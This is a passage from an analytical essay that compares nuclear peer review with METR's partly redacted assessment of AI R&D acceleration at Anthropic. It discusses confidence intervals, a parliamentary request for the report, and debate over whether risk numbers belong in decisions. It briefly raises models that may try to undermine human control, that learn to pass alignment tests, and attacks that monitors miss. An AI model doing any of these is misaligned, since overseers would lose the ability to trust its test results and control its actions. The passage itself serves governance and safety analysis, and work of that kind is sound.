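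The later assessment also used data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models made that interpretation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Readers can check only some of METR's conclusions:

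| Question | METR's answer | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are benchmark scores rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The range and the alternative analyses |
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks? | About 2 times | Only part of the evidence |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 80 percent | Only part of the evidence, and the figure is a subjective estimate |
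| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between capabilities and safety? | None | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped the planned check |

The benchmark estimate shows why access to the analysis matters. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Reactor analysts face a similar choice when they decide which pumps belong in a group. A reader who disagrees with METR's choice can at least see how much it changes the estimate.

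Readers mostly have to trust METR for the broader conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

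METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it could not test whether their recorded scores were right. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A nuclear reviewer who writes an unwelcome finding may lose business too, but the plant still needs a peer review from someone.

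### Confidential evidence and a regulator

Plant owners also generally keep peer review reports private, so secrecy alone doesn't make METR's review weaker than a nuclear one. The important difference is that the NRC sees the relevant findings and can audit the plant's risk model, which lets its staff catch a reviewer's mistakes.

A British parliamentary committee has been trying to obtain similar access. It asked for the unredacted METR report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and said of the redactions, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason to withhold information from publication is not a reason to withhold it from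 a body that has to scrutinise the company.

That argument fits the nuclear arrangement well. Confidential disclosure would protect Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors while giving someone other than METR a chance to disagree. But a parliamentary committee has less technical expertise than the NRC and would probably need its own evaluators to interpret the evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure", which could give regulators, researchers and the public different amounts of detail.

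A review system also needs a way to make companies take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Nuclear owners can also skip parts of the recommended process, but they then face a longer NRC review. An AI developer would have a comparable incentive only if it needed a regulator's approval for something it wanted to do.

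### Whether anyone should use the numbers

Some of this evidence supports the more radical position that nobody should use such numbers for decisions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) provides much of the argument for that position but doesn't go that far. Cotra, who works at METR and writes in a personal capacity, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Training may have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI will suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

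On this view, a Bayesian update could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. SaferAI's range for annual ransomware losses with the AI of late 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If a law set the limit at $1 billion, the estimate would not show whether the risk was above or below it, and a developer would have an incentive to adjust the assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit.

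A company that calls a risk "very low" instead of giving a number has still made an estimate, and outsiders will find it harder to show that the estimate is wrong. METR could challenge Anthropic's statement about a factor of 2 because it contained a number. The NRC takes a middle course with reactors, considering the core damage frequency but not deciding a request on that number alone.

Cotra's priority is to produce and publish much more evidence, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did good work. The candidate rules fit this priority because most of them govern evidence and not the final total. They would be most useful for quantities that a developer can count, such as harmful actions per task or the share of attacks that a monitor misses. The evidence is far too weak to support multiplying such figures by expert guesses to get a yearly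 probability of catastrophe, and then using the product as a pass mark. If earlier versions led a developer to expect one harmful action in 10,000 tasks and its new agent takes 20, the developer has enough reason to delay the release without that calculation.
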